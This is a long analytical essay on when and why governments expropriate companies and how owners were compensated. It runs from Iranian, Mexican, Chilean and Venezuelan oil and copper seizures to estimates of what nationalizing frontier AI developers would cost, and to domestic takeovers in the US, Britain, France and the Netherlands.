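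Their evidence on democracy is weaker than their evidence on price. When Mahdavi used the other study's list of seizures, a country's democracy score made no clear difference. Duncan found the reverse for mines, with democracies more likely to expropriate. He estimated that in a boom year in the 1960s or 1970s, the chance of expropriation was 6 per cent in the most autocratic country and 50 per cent in the most democratic. He suggests that politicians who may soon lose office would rather take the money now than leave it to their rivals. Duncan's data include broken tax agreements, which are easier for a parliament to vote through, but he reports similar results for each form of expropriation.

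Christensen's *Democracy and Expropriations* (2010) offers a way to reconcile these findings. It separates democratic constraints, which limit what leaders can do, from competition for office, which changes what they want to do. In Christensen's model, more competition raises the risk of expropriation in countries where competition starts out low or moderate. A country that holds contested elections before it has strong courts and a strong parliament could therefore be riskier for an investor than a settled dictatorship.

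### Iran in 1951

Iran nationalized its oil when prices were low and its leaders faced more constraints than those of most undemocratic governments. Both facts made a seizure unlikely, according to the statistical evidence. Mahdavi therefore compares Iran with Saudi Arabia, which produced about as much oil by the late 1940s but left its foreign company in place for another 25 years.

The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP, produced Iran's oil under a 1933 agreement, and the British government owned most of its shares. Many Iranian politicians thought Britain had forced the agreement on Iran. In 1947 Iran's parliament demanded that Iranian officials be present when the company made decisions affecting royalties. The company refused to open its books fully, and Iranians complained about its treatment of Iranian workers and its preference for foreign managers.

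In 1949 the company offered Iran somewhat higher royalties. Hossein Makki, an opposition member of parliament, pointed out that Iran would receive seven shillings a ton, while Iraq was negotiating for eighteen and Venezuela already received about thirty. Parliament rejected the deal. Britain told the prime minister to take it or leave it, and ruled out an equal split of profits.

Ali Razmara, who became prime minister in 1950, asked for new talks, but Britain refused. He had to put the same deal to parliament again, and it failed again. In early March 1951, after a winter of street demonstrations, Razmara spoke out against nationalization, and within days an Islamist militant group assassinated him. On 20 March parliament passed a bill to nationalize the industry. Its sponsor was Mohammad Mossadegh, whose party had won only 8 of 143 seats the year before. He soon became prime minister.

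Britain used warships to enforce an embargo on Iranian oil. The last British staff left the refinery at Abadan in October 1951. Iran had the wells and the refinery, but few experienced managers and almost no buyers. Output fell from more than 600,000 barrels a day in 1950 to about 20,000 in 1952. Two years of talks failed, and in August 1953 the CIA and Britain's MI6 organised a coup that removed Mossadegh and restored the Shah's power. In 1954 a consortium of American, British, Dutch and French companies took over running the industry. Anglo-Iranian received 40 per cent of the consortium, and Iran received about half of the profits, the split that Britain had refused five years earlier.

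Saudi Arabia got half of the net revenue from its oil by agreement. The oil belonged to Aramco, a consortium of American companies. In 1948 the Saudi government asked whether the income tax that Aramco paid to the United States could come to Saudi Arabia instead. Under an agreement of 30 December 1950, the king taxed Aramco's net revenue until the two sides had equal shares. Much of this money would otherwise have gone to Washington, so the American treasury bore a good part of the cost. Saudi Arabia declared all its outstanding claims settled. It did not begin to take over Aramco until 1974, and then did so in stages.

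| | Iran | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Host state's share of oil revenue, 1943–1951 | 27 per cent | 62 per cent |
| Host state's revenue per ton, 1938–1951 | $0.41 | $3.16 |
| Foreign revenue for each $1 the host state received, 1938–1951 | $3.14 | $0.99 |

Mahdavi concludes that an equal split might have prevented the seizure. The comparison with Saudi Arabia supports this, but the two countries differed in other ways, including politically. The Saudi king could accept an offer on his own authority, while an Iranian prime minister needed approval from a parliament that had turned against the company. Mahdavi's figures show that by 1949 the new terms had brought Iran's position roughly level with Saudi Arabia's. Iranians still rejected them, so a fair offer may come too late after years of bad terms. They also wanted control, which a higher royalty would not have given them.

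The Shah of Iran made the same kind of comparison twenty years later. Mahdavi writes for ISEP, an energy policy institute at Johns Hopkins University, that the Shah accepted a higher tax on the oil companies in 1971 as a fair deal. When the companies then gave Saudi Arabia, Iraq and the Emirates better terms, he demanded a new arrangement, and in 1973 he took complete control of the industry.

Other governments learned from what happened to Mossadegh. British officials had argued that a settlement on his terms would endanger British and American oil interests everywhere. According to Paltseva and colleagues, very few developing countries dared to renegotiate with foreign companies in the decade that followed. Iraq was an early exception, taking back most of its foreign consortium's concession area by law in 1961. If governments watch what happens to the first to act, that would explain both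 the lull after 1953 and the spread of seizures in the 1970s.

### A list of triggers

A company that has invested heavily in assets it cannot move is exposed to seizure for decades. The triggers below help explain why a government seizes it in one year rather than another, and readers can check for each one in any industry.

- Profits have jumped, and the state's share has not risen with them. This has the strongest support, from both oil and mines.
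- The state or the public can see that the owners keep more than the state receives, or that other governments get better terms. The evidence is mainly Iran and Saudi Arabia.
- The company has refused to renegotiate. This also rests mostly on Iran.
- Another government, especially a neighbour, has recently seized a similar company and got away with it. Mahdavi's data support this, though shared circumstances may explain part of it.
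- Nobody abroad is both able and willing to punish a seizure. The timing of the 1970s wave fits, but several other things changed in those years.
- A new government regards the old contracts as illegitimate. Kennedy's case studies support this strongly for mass seizures. In Duncan's data on mines, newly independent countries seized more often, but changes of government made no difference.
- Outsiders own an industry that the public considers vital. This fits Chile and most former colonies.
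- Few institutions can stop the leader. The studies of oil support this, and Duncan's study of mines contradicts it.

Kennedy, Duncan, and Guriev and colleagues counted only seizures of foreign-owned property, so their lists leave out takeovers of domestic companies. The host states were mostly poor and had weak courts. Duncan also checked Australia and Canada and found 11 expropriations in the same seven minerals between 1960 and 1996, again concentrated in boom years (9.3 per cent against 1.3 per cent). State or provincial governments carried out four of them. Mahdavi's estimate for the United States peaked at 10 per cent in 1974, and no nationalization followed.

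Paltseva and colleagues found no new delays in production in countries with strong institutions, which suggests that companies thought those institutions protected them.

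## What were the owners paid, and what would an AI developer cost?

When a court can make a government pay for a company it has taken, the amount depends on how the court measures value. Book value is what the company's assets cost, less depreciation. Market value is what a buyer would pay for the company, including the profits the buyer expects. Governments have usually argued for book value and owners for market value. For an AI developer, the gap between the two is very large.

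### The quarrel over the standard

In 1938, after Mexico had expropriated American-owned farmland and then the oil industry, the US Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, insisted on "prompt, adequate and effective" payment. He meant payment with little delay, at full value, and in money the owner could take abroad and spend. Mexico replied that no universally accepted rule required this when a state expropriated property as part of a general reform, and that its own laws would determine when and how it paid.

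Mexico's position followed that of the Argentine jurist Carlos Calvo, who argued in the nineteenth century that foreigners deserve the same treatment as nationals and no better, and should take their complaints to local courts. Chile made a similar argument when it nationalized its copper in 1971. According to *The Nationalization of Chile's Large Copper Companies in Contemporary Interstate Relations* (Fleming, 1973), Chile accepted a duty to pay but denied that any international standard fixed the amount.

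In 1962 the UN General Assembly tried to settle the matter with Resolution 1803, which required "appropriate compensation" under both the expropriating state's rules and international law. Washington could interpret "appropriate" as Hull's standard, and Latin American governments could interpret it as Calvo's. In 1974 the General Assembly adopted a charter on states' economic rights that dropped the reference to international law, let the expropriating state weigh whatever circumstances it thought relevant, and left disputes to that state's own courts. The United States, Britain and four other rich countries voted against it.

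Arbitrators mostly followed the 1962 resolution rather than the 1974 charter. In 1977 the arbitrator in a case between Texaco and Libya held that the resolution reflected international law, because both rich and poor countries had voted for it, and that the charter did not. In 1982 a tribunal rejected Kuwait's argument that it owed the oil company Aminoil only book value. It also rejected Aminoil's claim to all the profits it would have made until its concession ran out in 2008. It awarded Aminoil about $180 million, including interest, which was between the amounts the two sides had argued for.

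Governments then settled much of the argument by signing more than two thousand investment treaties, starting in the 1960s and especially in the 1990s. Many Latin American governments signed them. Most of the treaties require the state to pay the market value the property had just before the seizure, and many let the owner take the state to arbitration.

A compensation standard does little for owners if the state does not pay. Fleming cites a State Department count of 115 takings of businesses with American owners in non-communist countries since 1961. Seventy of them were still unresolved in late 1971.

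### Mexico, 1938

The Mexican seizure began as a dispute over wages. The oil workers' union demanded 65 million pesos in pay and benefits, and the foreign companies offered 14 million. A government arbitration board had experts examine the companies' accounts, then ordered the companies to pay 26 million pesos, about $7 million. Jesús Silva Herzog, one of the experts, told the companies that Royal Dutch Shell's Mexican subsidiary, El Águila, sold oil to a sister company for $1.96 a barrel when the market price was $3.19. The low price moved profits out of reach of both the Mexican treasury and the union.

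Mexico's Supreme Court upheld the order on 1 March 1938, but the companies still did not pay. At a last meeting, President Lázaro Cárdenas offered his personal guarantee that the strikes would end if the companies paid the 26 million. According to witnesses, a company representative answered, "You?", and Cárdenas ended the meeting. On 18 March he expropriated the industry.

Cárdenas promised compensation, and Mexican law gave the state up to ten years to pay it. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether the companies should be paid for the oil still underground. Contemporary reports put the foreign holdings at about $450 million, which makes sense only if the reserves are included. Mexico held that the reserves already belonged to the nation under its 1917 constitution, and that it therefore owed the companies only for what they had built. Crowds brought jewellery and live chickens to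 a Mexico City theatre to help pay the debt. The companies organised a boycott, and Mexico bartered oil to Germany for machinery.

Sinclair, one of the American companies, broke with the others in 1940 and accepted about $8.5 million. In November 1941, because the US government was anxious to have Mexico on its side in the war, the two governments appointed one expert each to value the other American holdings. Five months later the experts set the price at about $24 million, or $29 million with interest. Meanwhile, the US government gave Mexico loans and currency support worth more than that.

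El Águila, which had produced most of Mexico's oil, did not settle until 1947. It got $81 million, or about $130 million with interest, and Mexico made the last payment in 1962. The economic historian Noel Maurer argued in 2011 that the companies received more than adequate compensation for what they had lost, though these sums look small beside $450 million. The workers did worse, as the government postponed their promised raise and then cut wages.

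### Chile, 1971

Chile bought about half of its copper industry before it seized the rest. In 1967 President Eduardo Frei's government paid the American company Kennecott $80 million for 51 per cent of El Teniente, a huge underground mine. That price valued the whole mine at about $160 million, which almost nobody thought was right. Kennecott's accounts had shown about $72 million before a revaluation. Independent appraisers then arrived at $244 million, and a left-wing union federation at $65.7 million. All of these figures were supposed to be book values. Kennecott also agreed to lend $80 million back to the mine for its expansion, so Chile put off the real cost for several years.

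In 1969 Frei bought 51 per cent of two mines from Anaconda, another American company, again at book value. He paid about $175 million in twelve-year notes. The contract priced the other 49 per cent at a multiple of the mines' average yearly profits.

Salvador Allende won the presidency in 1970 promising to take everything at once, and in July 1971 Congress unanimously approved the constitutional amendment. It limited compensation to book value and allowed deductions for badly invested loans, defective equipment and past excess profits. Allende counted any yearly profit above 10 per cent of book value since 1955 as excessive, for a total of $774 million. According to Fleming, the deductions left four of the five mining companies with no compensation.

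A low book value therefore hurt the owners both by reducing the sum from which Chile made its deductions and by lowering the threshold above which profits counted as excessive. The companies replied that they had earned those profits legally and paid Chilean tax on them. Allende's government answered that the owners of the three largest mines had sent $10.8 billion abroad in sixty years, more than its $10.5 billion estimate of Chile's entire national wealth.

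Kennecott sued in European courts over shipments of Chilean copper. The army overthrew Allende in September 1973, and in 1974 the new military government kept the mines but settled with all three American owners: about $253 million for Anaconda, $68 million for Kennecott and $42 million for Cerro, mostly in notes payable over several years. The companies were paid because the government changed, which an owner cannot plan for.

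### Venezuela, 2007

In the 1990s Venezuela invited foreign companies to develop the heavy oil of the Orinoco Belt on the generous terms that Hajzler describes. In February 2007, when oil was far more expensive, President Hugo Chávez decreed that the state oil company, PDVSA, must own at least 60 per cent of every project. Chevron, Total, BP and Norway's Statoil accepted smaller shares. ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips refused, and Venezuela had taken their stakes by the end of June.

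Exxon had invested about $750 million in its main project, according to its accounts, and claimed more than $10 billion. An arbitration tribunal of the International Chamber of Commerce awarded it $908 million against PDVSA, under a contract that capped such payments. In 2014 a second tribunal, at the World Bank's arbitration centre, awarded it $1.6 billion against Venezuela itself. A review committee annulled most of that award in 2017 because the tribunal had mishandled the effect of the cap. In 2023 a new tribunal put the total at about $985 million, which left $77 million to pay on top of the first award. After sixteen years, Exxon had won somewhat more than book value and less than a tenth of its claim.

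ConocoPhillips had more at stake. It wrote off $4.5 billion in 2007 and claimed about $30 billion. It won awards of $2 billion against PDVSA in 2018 and $8.7 billion against Venezuela in 2019, for losses that partly overlap. After Caribbean courts seized PDVSA's oil and storage terminals at ConocoPhillips's request, PDVSA soon agreed to pay the $2 billion in instalments, but it stopped in 2019 after paying roughly $800 million. A committee rejected Venezuela's last challenge to the larger award in January 2025. A year later, with interest still accumulating, ConocoPhillips's chief executive told President Trump that Venezuela owed the company about $12 billion.

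The company is also one of many creditors with a claim on Citgo, PDVSA's American refining business. In November 2025 a Delaware judge approved a $5.9 billion bid for Citgo's parent company, about a third of what the creditors claimed.

Venezuelan officials say the state took back control of its oil from contracts an earlier government had signed on giveaway terms, and offered every company a place in the new projects, which most took. They treated Exxon's first award as a victory because it was so far below the claim. Venezuela withdrew from the World Bank's arbitration centre in 2012, but the cases already under way continued. It later blamed American sanctions for its failure to pay. The centre's tribunal ruled in 2013 that Venezuela had not negotiated with ConocoPhillips in good faith. One of its three members, Georges Abi-Saab, dissented, pointing to leaked American diplomatic cables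 that described Venezuela as willing to bargain over the price.

| Owner | Claim | Award or settlement | Money received |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies in Mexico except Sinclair | Share of about $450 million | $24 million (1942) | About $29 million with interest, by the late 1940s |
| El Águila in Mexico | Share of about $450 million | $81 million (1947) | About $130 million with interest, by 1962 |
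| Three American companies in Chile | Value as working businesses | $363 million (1974) | Mostly notes, paid over several years |
| ExxonMobil in Venezuela | Over $10 billion | $985 million (2023) | Most of it in 2012, partly by cancelling debts |
| ConocoPhillips in Venezuela | About $30 billion | $2 billion and $8.7 billion, partly overlapping | About $800 million, by 2019 |

### What an American court would count

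If the US government seized an American company, the owners could not use investment treaties, which protect foreigners. They would rely on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property. Courts normally take this to mean fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the day of the taking. They measure the owner's loss, not the government's gain.

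That rule gives little guidance on valuing a running business. When the government takes a shop to build a road, it usually pays for the land and building but not for the lost trade, because the shopkeeper can open somewhere else. The Supreme Court made an exception in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949). During the Second World War the Army took over a laundry in Omaha, kept most of its employees and washed soldiers' uniforms there for more than three years. The company had no other plant, so it lost touch with the households on its delivery routes. The Court held that the Army had taken the use of the business as well as the building, and that the owner could claim for the value of those routes if a buyer would have paid for them. Lawyers call this extra worth of a working business its going-concern value.

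An AI developer would have a strong claim of this kind if the government kept selling access to its models. Its customer relationships, reputation and assembled staff would all count, even though none appears at full value in its accounts. If officials copied the weights but left the company in business, the owners would have to show how much the copying had reduced the value of their secret.

Courts also exclude from compensation some value that the government itself creates. In *United States v. Miller* (1943) the Supreme Court refused to make the government pay for a rise in land prices that its own project had caused. In *United States v. Cors* (1949) it excluded the part of a tugboat's price that came from the government's wartime demand for tugs. In *United States v. Fuller* (1973) it let the government ignore the value that a rancher's land gained from his permits to graze cattle on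 the federal land next to it.

These cases concern land and boats, so it is uncertain how far they apply to AI, but their reasoning carries over. A developer could not demand a higher price on the grounds that the Pentagon badly needed its model. If Congress licensed only three companies to train frontier models, and their shares rose because they had few rivals, the government could argue that it owed nothing for the increase. That argument would be much weaker for value from ordinary customers.

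### A company that was worthless without the state

Owners can also get nothing because their company has already failed. In September 2008 the insurer AIG could not meet its obligations on contracts that insured mortgage securities. The Federal Reserve offered a loan of up to $85 billion at a very high interest rate and demanded 79.9 per cent of the company's equity. AIG's directors accepted within hours, without a shareholder vote. In 2011 Starr International, a major shareholder run by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued the government for $25 billion.

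In 2015 Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Federal Reserve had no legal power to take the equity in return for a loan. He awarded Starr no damages, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would have been worthless. In 2017 an appeals court threw out his ruling against the Federal Reserve, holding that the claim belonged to AIG and not to its shareholders. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2018. The government had committed about $182 billion to AIG in total, and it reported a profit of nearly $23 billion after selling its last shares.

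Whether AIG's example fits an AI developer depends on why the developer is in trouble. If it could not pay for its chips and no investor would help, its owners would have a weak case against a rescue on AIG's terms. Schneier on Security proposed nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic in this situation. If the developer collapsed because the state ordered its models offline, a court would have to decide whether to value it as it stood before the order.

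Anthropic was not close to needing a rescue in late 2026. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

### The price of OpenAI and Anthropic

Until November 2026, the only prices for OpenAI and Anthropic came from private funding rounds. OpenAI's March 2026 round valued it at $852 billion. Anthropic's May round valued it at $965 billion, above OpenAI for the first time (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI*, 2026).

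Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November, after selling them at $83 each. They opened at $111.50, which valued the company at $2.01 trillion, and closed that day at $97.17, or about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). By 22 November the price had fallen to $88.91, according to InTickers' *Anthropic, PBC (ANT) Stock Analysis*.

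The cost also depends on which shares are counted. Bercea, in *Anthropic IPO*, finds 13.22 billion shares outstanding in the final prospectus, but about 18.14 billion including options and shares promised to employees and others. The larger count is the better guide because a government that took the whole company would have to deal with those promises too. It overstates the cost slightly, since option holders must pay to exercise their options. At $88.91 a share, the larger count gives about $1.61 trillion.

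For comparison, the US federal government spent about $7 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, of which roughly $0.9 trillion went on defence.

| Stake | Anthropic | OpenAI | Both, as a share of a year's federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | $81 billion | $43 billion | 1.8 per cent |
| 50 per cent | $806 billion | $426 billion | 18 per cent |
| 100 per cent | $1,613 billion | $852 billion | 35 per cent |

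Washington could therefore easily afford a small stake in both companies. Half of Anthropic would cost nearly as much as a year's defence budget. Buying both companies outright would more than double the annual federal deficit, which was about $1.8 trillion in 2025, though the government would own valuable companies in return. The 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would cost nothing if the company gave it to the government, as it has discussed.

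A government that wanted only control might take just Anthropic's two special classes of stock, which elect the board but carry no claim on profits. Porcaro thinks it would owe something for them, because control of Anthropic is worth something, but possibly far less than the company's market value. The investors would keep their shares and would have to argue that the seizure had ruined them. Porcaro sees two weaknesses in that argument. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors put the company's mission ahead of profit, and its prospectus warns that the trust may act against the shareholders' financial interests.

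Courts measure the owner's loss, which helps the government here because the trustees have no financial stake to lose. The result is odd, because the people with the most money at risk own none of the property the state would be taking. Courts might well resist it, especially if Anthropic's share price collapsed on the day of the taking. According to Porcaro, Alphabet's non-voting shares trade only slightly below its voting shares, but that discount measures the value of a small investor's vote, not the value of the power to run the company.

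A government that acquired the shares would also take on Anthropic's obligations, which would add to the cost. Nolan reports from the company's amended filing of 2 November that it had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The stated commitments alone equal about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. A government that meant to keep training models would need most of that compute, but one that seized Anthropic to halt development would be paying for data centres it did not want to use, unless it could cancel the contracts or find other customers for the data centres.

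### Three measures, three prices

The accounts of a frontier developer are a poor guide to its worth. Nolan reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Its operations lost $567 million that quarter, after earning $974 million the quarter before. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge. The company had issued notes that convert into shares, and when the shares became more valuable, the debt on its books grew. Mowshowitz makes the same point about the loss of about $80 billion in the first half of the year, when the business took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent.

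Book value gives the lowest price. Buyers in the November offering paid $83 a share, but each share was backed by only $9.70 in tangible assets after debts, according to the prospectus figures that Bercea quotes. Across 13.22 billion shares, those assets come to about $128 billion, while the same shares had a market value of $1.10 trillion. About $105 billion of the assets had come from investors that same month, through the offering and a private sale of shares to seven companies. Without that money, the figure would be nearer $23 billion. Accounting rules treat most research spending as a cost in the year it happens, so book value includes almost nothing for the model weights, which a government would most want. Under Chile's 1971 rule, Washington could have taken Anthropic and paid its owners little more than investors had put in that month.

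A valuation based on forecast profits can produce almost any price, depending on the growth assumed. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter, which leaves out stock-based pay and some charitable charges, was 15 per cent, equivalent to about $10 billion a year in profit. If profit never grew, an investor who wanted a 10 per cent return would pay about $100 billion for the company. The market price of $1.61 trillion makes sense only if profits grow enormously.

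Suppose instead that a developer earns nothing for five years and $200 billion a year from the sixth year on. An investor who wants a 10 per cent return would pay about $1.24 trillion today. One who thinks the business riskier and wants 15 per cent would pay about $660 billion on the same forecast. Exxon and ConocoPhillips fought over assumptions of this kind for more than a decade, even though they knew roughly how much oil was in the ground.

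The threat of seizure lowers a company's price in the same way a higher required return does. If an investor who wants a 10 per cent return also sees a 5 per cent chance each year that the state will take the company and pay nothing, the price of that developer falls from $1.24 trillion to about $610 billion. A government that threatened for long enough could then pay the "market price" and save about half. The saving depends on investors expecting to be underpaid. If they were sure of full payment, the price would barely move.

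Investment treaties keep the threat of seizure from lowering compensation by setting the value before the seizure, or before news of it got out. American courts apply a similar rule to land that a government project has blighted. The rule is harder to apply to an AI developer, because the threat is mixed up with ordinary regulation and may build up over years. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). After the Commerce Department's order in June, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that anyone betting on these companies should have seen government intervention coming. The government could argue that buyers knew of the danger and paid less for their shares because of it.

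Political risk has not visibly lowered Anthropic's valuation so far. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, before the order, and at about $1.5 trillion in November. The November figure uses the larger share count and includes about $105 billion of new money. Anthropic's revenue was growing so fast that any discount for political risk would be hard to see.

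## When have rich democracies taken over companies at home?

Takeovers by rich democracies at home are a closer precedent for the leading AI developers than the oil and copper seizures. War prompted many of these domestic takeovers. Others arose from a new military technology, a party's economic programme, or fear that an important factory would close or move abroad.

### War

In December 1917, eight months after the United States entered the First World War, loaded freight cars were backing up for miles outside the eastern ports. The law forbade competing railways to pool their traffic, which made it hard for them to share cars and tracks, and the federal regulator had held down their rates. On 28 December President Woodrow Wilson took control of nearly all the railways under a clause in a 1916 army funding law that let the president take over transport in wartime. William McAdoo, the Treasury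 Secretary, ran them as a single system. He pooled the cars, cut duplicate passenger trains, and raised wages and freight rates.

The shareholders still owned the railways. Under a law of March 1918, the government promised to pay them a yearly rent equal to each company's average operating income over the three years to June 1917, and to return control of the railways within 21 months of a peace treaty. The owners therefore had a steady income while the government bore the losses, which came to more than $1 billion.

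McAdoo asked Congress to extend federal control for five years, and the railway unions wanted the government to buy the companies. Congress refused both. The owners got their railways back on 1 March 1920, after 26 months, but with less freedom than before. The new law let the regulator set minimum as well as maximum rates, and it required each railway to hand over half of any earnings above 6 per cent of the value of its property.

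Wilson also took over the telephone and telegraph companies in August 1918. The war ended in November, but the government kept them until the following summer.

During and just after the Second World War, Presidents Roosevelt and Truman seized dozens of factories, mines and railways, mostly to end strikes or enforce labour rulings. One target was Montgomery Ward, a profitable chain of shops whose chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to obey a labour board's order on union membership. In April 1944 two soldiers carried Avery out of his Chicago office. The Army took over Montgomery Ward's operations in seven cities that December and returned them in October 1945. Truman also seized the steel mills in 1952, but the Supreme Court stopped him.

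### A new military technology

Before the First World War, the main radio company in the United States was American Marconi, an affiliate of the British Marconi company. The Navy took over its stations when America entered the war, and in 1918 bought most of the coastal ones. Josephus Daniels, the Secretary of the Navy, then asked Congress to give the Navy a permanent monopoly on radio. A House committee shelved the bill in January 1919.

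The Navy then tried to get the technology into American hands without a law. General Electric was about to sell the Marconi companies 24 of its new transmitters, the best available for sending signals across oceans. In April 1919 two naval officers asked General Electric not to sell and to consider an American radio company instead. General Electric founded the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) that October, bought out the British stake in American Marconi and merged the business into RCA. American Marconi's managers had told their shareholders that government officials firmly objected to the British stake. The company had reason to take the objection seriously, because the Navy held its long-distance stations until March 1920.

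The US government never owned a share of RCA. The company's rules limited foreigners to 20 per cent of the stock and let a government representative attend board meetings. American Marconi's shareholders received RCA shares for their old ones, while the British Marconi company permanently lost its position in America.

Atomic energy, by contrast, came under state ownership. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which became the sole owner of fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb) and of the plants that made it in quantity. The Act abolished patents on inventions useful only for producing fissile material or for weapons, and offered their holders compensation. Private companies could work on the programme only as contractors in government-owned plants.

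By 1954 the Soviet Union and Britain both had the bomb, so secrecy was less useful to the United States, and electricity companies were interested in reactors. A new Atomic Energy Act that year let private companies own and run reactors under licence, and allowed patents on civilian uses. The Atomic Energy Commission owned the fuel until Congress permitted private ownership in 1964. The ban on weapons patents is still in force.

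### Ideology and economic planning

The British government took over the country's coal mines twice, first temporarily and then for almost 48 years. It controlled them during the First World War. In 1919 a majority of a royal commission favoured nationalizing them, but the prime minister, David Lloyd George, declined, and the owners got them back in 1921. After the Second World War, the Labour Party won an election on a programme of public ownership. Parliament passed a nationalization law in 1946, and on 1 January 1947 the new National Coal Board took over 958 collieries from about 800 companies, at a price of about £165 million set by a tribunal. The government sold what remained in 1994, mainly to a newer mining company, RJB Mining.

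Steel was more contested because the industry was profitable and its owners did not want to sell. Labour nationalized the largest steel companies in February 1951 and paid shareholders in government stock, based on the companies' stock-market prices. The Conservatives won the election that October and passed a law in 1953 to return the companies to private owners. By 1963 only one large producer was still state-owned. Labour returned to power and nationalized the 14 largest companies in 1967, this time merging them into a single British Steel Corporation. Margaret Thatcher's government sold it on the stock market in 1988.

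Labour went into the 1950 election planning to nationalize sugar refining. The refiner Tate & Lyle campaigned against the plan with a cartoon sugar lump, Mr Cube, on its packets. Labour won only narrowly and dropped the idea.

France went further in February 1982, when President François Mitterrand's government took full ownership of five large industrial groups, among them the glassmaker Saint-Gobain, and of dozens of banks. Several of these companies were healthy, and their owners fought the law. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, accepted the nationalization but struck down the compensation formula, so parliament had to raise the payments. Before the law passed, control of the Swiss subsidiary of the bank Paribas had moved to a Geneva holding company, out of the French state's reach. A conservative government started selling the companies in 1986, and the state owned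 Saint-Gobain for less than five years.

### Factories that might close or leave

The two most recent takeovers concern foreign-owned companies, one Dutch and one British. Both have changed since they made headlines in 2025.

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes huge numbers of simple chips for cars, phones and solar panels. The Chinese company Wingtech owns it. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. His order barred Nexperia and its 30 entities worldwide from changing their assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Hasn’t Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov’t Lifting Order*. In the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), Karremans told parliament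 that he acted because the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving production equipment, money and knowledge to a foreign company of his own.

A week later, on 7 October, the Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam, a court that handles disputes over how companies are run, suspended Zhang and gave an administrator almost all the votes attached to Wingtech's shares (Nexperia, 2025). Wingtech's holding company kept a single share so that it could still attend shareholder meetings. The court states on Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website, that the minister's order played no role in its decision.

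China responded by blocking exports of Nexperia's Chinese-made chips, and carmakers in several countries ran short of them. China eased the ban in early November, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention*, Nexperia must still inform the minister of certain transfers.

Suspending the order did not restore Wingtech's control of the company. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber opened a formal investigation and kept its own measures in place, which left Wingtech "locked out of its subsidiary for the foreseeable future", according to Caixin's *Dutch Court Orders Probe Into Nexperia, Keeps Wingtech Frozen Out* (2026). Zhang denies the allegations and wants €8 billion in damages from the Dutch government, according to DutchNews.nl (2026).

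The dispute has since spread to the Chinese courts. In late summer a court in Dongguan froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a sister company, according to a Wingtech filing cited in Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). In November Nexperia sued its parent, Wingtech, for an estimated $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). The Enterprise Chamber then ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million if it refuses. Wingtech replied that the ruling has no effect in China and that it would appeal, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

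Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court's officials are now asking investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake. A majority sale would make Wingtech's temporary loss of control permanent. The Dutch state has not taken any of Nexperia's shares, but Wingtech's own shares had lost more than 70 per cent of their value in 2026 by mid-November, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

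British Steel is the successor to part of the corporation that Thatcher's government sold. The Chinese group Jingye bought it out of insolvency in 2020 for about £53 million, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese owner of British Steel seeks compensation after state takeover* (2026). In March 2025 Jingye said British Steel was losing £700,000 a day, turned down a £500 million government offer towards cleaner furnaces, and proposed to close the two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, the last in Britain. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government’s intervention in British Steel’s Scunthorpe site* (2026) reports that on 28 March officials advised ministers that there was no affordable way to keep making steel there, and that three days later they learned that orders of raw materials were being cancelled or diverted. Without those materials the furnaces would go cold.

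Parliament met on Saturday 12 April and passed the emergency *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* (2025) in one day. The Act lets a minister direct how a steelmaker in England uses particular assets. The government barred Jingye's representatives from the site and the company's accounts, although Jingye still owned every share. By the end of January 2026 the rescue had cost £377 million. The National Audit Office expected the total to pass £642 million by June and perhaps £1.5 billion in 2028.

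The British government was paying British Steel's bills without owning the company, and it could not agree a purchase price with the owner. It announced a nationalization bill in May. The Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act became law on 15 July 2026, and British Steel passed into public ownership overnight. *British Steel* (2026), from Hansard, the record of parliamentary debate, records that the minister apologised the next day because the transfer took effect before Parliament had seen the regulations. He blamed "commercial and diplomatic sensitivities".

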